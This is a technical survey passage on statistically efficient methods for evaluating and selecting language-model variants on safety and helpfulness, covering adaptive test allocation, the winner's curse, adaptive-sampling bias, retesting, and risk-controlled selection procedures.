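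The predictions can be wrong, so PULSE corrects them with a doubly robust estimator, as PFIwR does. Suppose a model has answered 60 of 100 questions correctly and PULSE predicts 630 correct answers to the other 900, when the true number is 540. Simply adding the two gives a score of 0.69 instead of 0.60. PULSE therefore draws one of the 900 questions at random, tests the model on it, and adds

900 × (actual score − predicted score)

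to the predicted total. This correction is −90 on average, which brings the expected score back to 0.60. One correction is very noisy, so PULSE averages the estimates from many steps. It also gives the predictions less weight when they seem poor. With the best weight, predictions that have a correlation of 0.7 with the real scores cut the variance by about half.

Tolochinsky and colleagues tested PULSE on recorded results from about 2,200 newer models, after training it on a similar number of older ones. They varied the difficulty by choosing subsets of 1,000 models in which the best model led the second-best by about 1, 2 or 3 percentage points. PULSE needed up to 46% fewer model calls than UCB-E to reach a 95% chance of finding the best model. A version of PULSE without the correction did worse than UCB-E, which makes no predictions.

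The main comparison did not include uniform allocation, but a rough calculation suggests it would have done badly. Spreading the largest budget, 540,800 calls, equally over 2,200 models gives each model about 246 questions and a standard error of up to 0.03, as large as the biggest of those leads. But a developer with 20 fine-tunes of a new model has fewer clearly weak models to ignore, and may not have thousands of earlier results to learn about the test questions from.

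Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, show that the best allocation also depends on how much each model matters. They give model m a weight ωₘ and prove that, if all scores are equally noisy, testing each model in proportion to √ωₘ minimizes the weighted uncertainty in a ranking. If all the weights are equal, uniform allocation is best. But the theorem ignores the distances between models, as they acknowledge, so it does not rule out adaptive allocation needing fewer evaluations when some models are much easier to rank than others.

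In the experiments, the model in rank r had a weight of 1/r², so it was tested in proportion to 1/r. With 15 models, the leader gets 30% of the tests and the last gets 2%, compared with 6.7% each under uniform allocation. The experiments replayed human ratings from 37 translation contests, with an average of 15 models and 570 items. Rankings were scored by a weighted rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and penalizes mistakes near the top most heavily. Uniform allocation averaged 0.924, and the best adaptive methods averaged about 0.95. A method that chose each test using the true ranking scored almost the same as the best adaptive methods, so there was little left to gain.

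Item order also matters. Some adaptive methods, including Successive Rejects, did worse than uniform allocation when the easiest items came first. The table compares Successive Rejects with uniform allocation.

| Order of items | Uniform | Successive Rejects | Successive Rejects, adjusted for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.924 | 0.949 | 0.950 |
| Easiest first | 0.873 | 0.749 | 0.912 |
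| Hardest first | 0.928 | 0.948 | 0.949 |

When the easiest items come first, a model dropped early has been tested only on easy items, so its average is too high. Zouhar and colleagues correct this by estimating each item's difficulty and predicting the missing scores. EGE is less prone to this problem because it compares only variants with the same number of tests. Methods such as UCB-E, which compare variants with different numbers of tests, need a random item order or an adjustment. The organizers of the 2026 WMT translation contest have already used adaptive testing for live human evaluation.

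### Choosing which answers to label

When people do the grading, labeling the answers may cost more than producing them. Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, therefore test every model on every request but choose which requests to label. Each label is a correct reference answer, so they can use it to score every model on that request.

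Their method, Select-LLM, keeps a probability P(j) that model j is the best. It picks the request with the smallest value of

the sum over all pairs of models j and k of P(j) × P(k) × (similarity between their answers),

where a model also counts as paired with itself. It then raises the probabilities of models whose answers resemble the reference answer. For example, suppose three models are equally likely to be best. If all three refuse a request in the same words, the sum is 1. If two refuse and one complies, and we count their answers as completely different, the sum is 5/9. Select-LLM asks for a label on the second request because the answer will help to separate the models.

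Durmazkeser and colleagues tested Select-LLM on recorded answers from 156 models across 23 data sets. To find the best model, it needed 14.9% to 81.8% fewer labels than the strongest of five other methods, one of which chose requests at random. Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Which LLM to pick?*, apply a similar idea to requests that arrive one at a time and report savings of up to 71.67%.

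Choosing requests by disagreement could suit safety testing, where most variants refuse most harmful requests and labeling identical refusals wastes graders' time. However, neither study measured safety. The chosen requests are also a biased sample, so results on them do not show how often a variant gives harmful answers or whether it meets a safety floor. If all the variants gave the same harmful answer to a request, there would be no disagreement and so no reason to label it.

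### When nearly every request draws a refusal

Adaptive testing showed no benefit in one experiment with harmful requests. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) allocated tests among prompts for one model, not among variants. They sent GPT-4o mini 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a collection of prompts for testing safety training. Because the model's answers vary, each request has its own probability of refusal, and they wanted to count the requests for which that probability is above 0.95.

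Their method keeps a probability distribution for each refusal rate. At each step, it chooses the request for which one more answer should most reduce the uncertainty in the count. Compared with going through all the requests in turn, it had no significant advantage on JailbreakBench. But it needed 43 to 44% fewer answers on average on GAIA and ALFWorld, two benchmarks of multi-step tasks, and less than half as many on MT-Bench, which they used to compare two models' answers.

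Kher and colleagues attribute the null result to the high threshold. GPT-4o mini refused most of the requests almost every time, but it takes many refusals to show that a rate is above 0.95. If all rates are equally likely at the start, the chance that the true rate is below 0.95 after n refusals in a row is 0.95^(n+1), which first drops below 5% at n = 58. Most of the requests therefore needed about the same large number of answers, much like variants with equal gaps. For a threshold of 0.8, 13 refusals are enough, so the method could stop sampling the clear cases early and concentrate on the few uncertain ones. With thresholds of 0.8 or lower, it saved 54 to 84% of the answers.

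Some of the exceptions were serious. With 90% probability, GPT-4o mini refused at least one of the 100 requests less than 2% of the time.

Kher and colleagues also extend the method to comparing two models. They pick the prompt that should most reduce the combined uncertainty about both models, then send it to both so that neither gets an easier set. In a simulation with half as many answers per model as there were prompts, this method found the better model in 84% of runs, compared with 73% for testing the prompts in turn.

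A developer choosing among variants could run into the same problem as on JailbreakBench. If every variant refuses almost all harmful requests, the differences in safety are tiny. Even a variant with poor helpfulness might be on the front because it is very slightly safer than the rest, and the developer cannot reject it without many safety tests. This is true of nearly every variant, so elimination saves few tests. If the developer allowed a tolerance on safety, or set a floor that all the variants clearly meet, the choice would depend on helpfulness, and elimination could drop the least helpful variants early.

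## How can the selected front be checked before anyone relies on it?

Whichever method allocates the tests, the search ends with a list of chosen variants and their measured scores. Those scores are usually too high because the search chose the variants partly for scoring well.

### Why the best score is usually a lucky one

Suppose ten variants all have a true safety of 0.80, and each gets 100 evaluations. Each measured score then has a standard error of 0.04. The largest of ten independent normal errors averages 1.54 standard errors, so the best measured score averages about 0.86. If the developer tests the winner again on new prompts, it will average 0.80. Statisticians call this overestimate the *winner's curse*, and it grows with the number of variants. With 100 such variants, the best measured score would average about 0.90.

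When the variants really differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the rest. If the true scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and each average has standard error e, the best of K measured scores is too high by an average of

κ_K × e²/√(s² + e²),

where κ_K is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws (1.54 for ten). If s and e are both 0.04, the winner beats the average variant by 0.087 in the tests but by only half as much in truth.

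Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured how much choosing the top-scoring model overstates its performance on 14 language model benchmarks. They split each benchmark's tasks at random, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other. On average, the top model's score on the first half was 2.38 percentage points too high. For full benchmarks, they estimate that the top score is 0.09 points too high on one with 988 tasks and 3.86 points too high on one with 50. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks, is 0.90 points. The record there rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.90 points.

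The excess can be much larger when a developer keeps using the same prompts to choose among new variants. Hu and Tang had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, keeping a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed set of questions. The final score on that set exceeded accuracy on separate questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

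### A front can show a trade-off that does not exist

Now suppose the ten variants also have a true helpfulness of 0.80, so they are all equally good. If the errors on the two scores are independent, about three variants will appear to be on the front, and their safety and helpfulness scores will both be too high by an average of about 0.027. The variant that looks safest will average 0.86 for safety and 0.80 for helpfulness, and the one that looks most helpful will average 0.80 for safety and 0.86 for helpfulness. The developer will see a trade-off between safety and helpfulness where there is none. With a third score, about five of the ten variants will appear to be on the front.

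Unbiased estimates for every variant, such as PULSE's, do not prevent this, because the developer still picks the variants whose estimates came out high.

The error bounds for EGE and similar algorithms limit only the chance of returning the wrong set, not the error in the reported scores. Suppose one variant's true scores are (0.90, 0.60) and another's are (0.60, 0.90). Fifty evaluations of each will almost always show that both are on the front, but the standard errors are still 0.04 for the higher scores and 0.07 for the lower ones. A lenient grader that added 0.05 to every safety score would make all of those scores wrong without changing which variants are on the front.

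### Bias from adaptive testing

Adaptive testing distorts the averages even before anyone picks a winner. Suppose a variant with a true score of 0.80 gets 100 evaluations, and then 300 more only if its average so far is above 0.80. If the first 100 results were unlucky, the average stays at about 0.768, but if they were lucky, the new results dilute the luck and bring the average down to about 0.808. Over many searches, the final averages have a mean of 0.788, which is below the true score. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) explains the bias in the same way.

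Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give an exact formula for the bias of a variant's average:

−Cov(average, number of tests) / E[number of tests].

Giving more tests to high scorers pushes averages down, while stopping after good results or reporting the highest scorer pushes them up. The net bias can be in either direction. For lil'UCB, an algorithm that finds the best arm with fixed confidence, the reported winner's average has been proven to be always biased upward.

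They do not analyze EGE, but it probably has both kinds of bias. If D has a lucky run on helpfulness, its gap looks large, so EGE accepts it early and runs no further tests that could lower its average. If a dominated variant has an unlucky run, EGE rejects it early and its average stays too low.

The bias from giving high scorers more tests is often small. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026) derive its size for UCB and related algorithms in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*. For two equally good variants with a success rate of 0.80 and a total of 3,000 tests, their results imply a downward bias of roughly a tenth of a standard error or less. Picking the best of ten variants adds an upward bias of 1.54 standard errors, so the developer should address the selection bias first.

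### Fresh prompts for the chosen variants

The simplest remedy is to retest the chosen variants using part of the budget and some prompts held back from the search. Retesting on the old prompts is not enough, because any advantage a variant happened to have on them will remain. The developer should also report the fresh results alone. In the example with ten equal variants, averaging the winner's first 100 results with 100 fresh ones would give 0.83, which is still too high.

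In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) found that 31 of 65 apparent improvements to a safety instruction held up on test data in one setting and 10 of 11 in another.

A small retest removes the bias but may leave a large random error. When Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions of each run on 64 fresh questions, the typical error in the reported improvement fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which was still as large as a typical improvement. Retesting also does not improve the choice itself. When they chose each rewrite on half of the questions and kept it only if it also won on the other half, the final instructions were no better than when they kept whatever scored highest.

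If evaluation prompts are scarce, the developer can split them repeatedly. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) freeze a shortlist of candidate prompts or programs after the search, then split a separate pool of questions in half ten times. Each time, they use one half to weight the candidates and the other to score the weighted mixture. On mathematics and law questions, the best candidate's ordinary score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value.

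Much of that difference comes from the weights, not luck. A candidate that scores 0.10 higher gets only about 10% more weight, so the reference value is close to the average of the shortlist. Zhang and colleagues also picked a single winner on one half and scored it on the other. The results were only 0.7 to 0.9 points below the ordinary score, and they are a better guide for a developer who will release one variant.

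### Splitting a budget of 3,000

Suppose the developer in the running example spends 2,000 evaluations on EGE-SR and holds back 1,000. The smaller search is less reliable. With uniform allocation, for example, the chance of a wrong front would rise from about 1% to nearly 5%. If the search returns A, B, C and D, each gets 250 fresh evaluations.

The developer now has eight scores to report. A 95% interval for a single score extends 1.96 standard errors each way. To make all eight intervals right at least 95% of the time, the *Bonferroni correction* divides the accepted 5% risk of error equally among them, so each must extend 2.73 standard errors. The two intervals for each variant form a rectangle that should contain its true scores.

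To confirm that a variant is on the front, the developer has to show that it beats each of the other three on at least one score. Confirming all four variants takes 12 comparisons, and the developer can use the search results to choose which score to check in each. With the same correction, each lead must be at least 2.64 standard errors. The table assumes that the fresh averages equal the true means and that the variants fail independently.

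| Variant | Safety | Helpfulness | Smallest lead to confirm | Standard errors | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.93–0.99 | 0.52–0.68 | over B on safety | 1.9 | undecided |
| B | 0.87–0.97 | 0.64–0.80 | over C on safety | 2.8 | yes |
| C | 0.78–0.90 | 0.73–0.87 | over B on helpfulness | 2.1 | undecided |
| D | 0.62–0.78 | 0.80–0.92 | over C on helpfulness | 1.8 | undecided |

The retest confirms only B, even though the search found exactly the right front. Testing the variants on the same prompts would help. If B also fails on three-quarters of the requests that A fails on, A's lead becomes 2.6 standard errors, which is almost enough. Without shared prompts, confirming all four variants would take about 2,200 fresh evaluations, more than the search used. The developer should therefore decide before the retest which claims matter. If the claim is that a variant meets a safety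 floor of 0.90, this retest is enough for A but not for B, though an exact interval for A would have a lower end nearer 0.91.

Retesting the chosen variants can show that one of them does not belong on the front, but not that the search missed one. To help catch such an omission, the developer can also retest the closest rejected variant, here E.

### Reporting undecided variants

A front that lists each model only as on or off doesn't show how close some of the decisions were. Xu and colleagues suggest also publishing each model's plausible range of ranks, which they estimate by repeatedly resampling the tasks with replacement and reranking the models. On SWE-bench Verified, the two tied leaders each had an 80% range of ranks 1 to 6, and 13 of the 173 models belonged to a leading group that the tasks could not separate. At 95%, the group grew to 24.

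The same samples can be used to correct the top score for luck. Xu and colleagues measure how much higher each sample's winner scores on that sample than on the full set of tasks, then scale the difference down because the samples are smaller than the full set. In the test with split benchmarks, this correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

A developer could resample prompts in the same way and report how often each variant appears on the front. This method assumes that every model answers every task, so it suits the retest better than the search. It also cannot correct for a developer reusing the same prompts.

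### Testing against a risk limit

If the main question is whether a variant is safe enough, the developer can build a statistical test into the selection. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, do this for any set of configurations and any limit α on the average loss, such as the share of unsafe answers:

1. For each configuration, assume that its true risk is above α.
2. Use fresh data to compute a p-value, which is small if the results would be very surprising under that assumption.
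3. Accept configurations with small enough p-values, using a rule that keeps the chance of accepting even one bad configuration below δ.

The developer can then release any accepted variant, including the one that looked most helpful on the same data, without weakening the safety guarantee. But if that variant is chosen for its high helpfulness score, the score is likely to be too high and needs its own retest. The safety guarantee covers only risk as the grader measures it.

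The simplest rule for the last step is the Bonferroni correction, which becomes strict when there are many variants. Suppose the limit is 10% unsafe answers, δ is 5% and each variant gets 1,000 fresh prompts. If only one variant is tested, it passes if its measured rate is at most about 8.4%. With 200 variants, the threshold falls to about 6.7%, so B, with a true rate of 8%, would usually fail.

*Fixed sequence testing* avoids this penalty. The developer puts the variants in order before seeing the fresh data, tests each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. A poor variant near the start will therefore end the procedure before the good ones are tested.

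In *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022) find the front on one part of the data, rank the variants on it by how likely they are to pass, and test them in that order on the other part. If none passes, the method returns nothing.

In the running example, the order for a floor of 0.90 would be A, B, C, D. If a safety test uses half as much of the budget as a joint evaluation, the 1,000 evaluations held back are enough for 2,000 safety tests. The developer could plan 250 for A and 1,750 for B. A would pass about 99% of the time, and B would then pass about 90% of the time. If B failed, the developer could still release A. This plan uses the budget much better than four equal retests if the developer needs only a safe variant and not a confirmed front.

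Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization*, point out that searching the whole front wastes effort on variants that will certainly fail the test or are far more cautious than necessary. They concentrate the search on variants that should only just pass. With a 5% limit on errors, δ = 10% and 5,000 fresh examples, a simple test based on Hoeffding's inequality requires a measured error rate of at most 3.5%. The tighter test they use in practice allows about 4.4%. The search picks each new variant by hypervolume improvement within a band around the test's threshold, and the band is wider when there is less search data.

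In their experiments on fairness, robustness, image generation and model compression, this method beat the alternatives in almost every case. With 50 configurations, it matched a uniform grid of more than 6,000. None of the experiments involved harmful requests, but a developer with a strict minimum for safety and expensive fine-tunes faces much the same problem.

*Conformal Calibration* (2025) applies Learn then Test to the settings of wireless networks. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026), an overview, cites a version that limits a quantile of the loss instead of its average. That version could suit a developer who worries more about the worst requests than the typical one.
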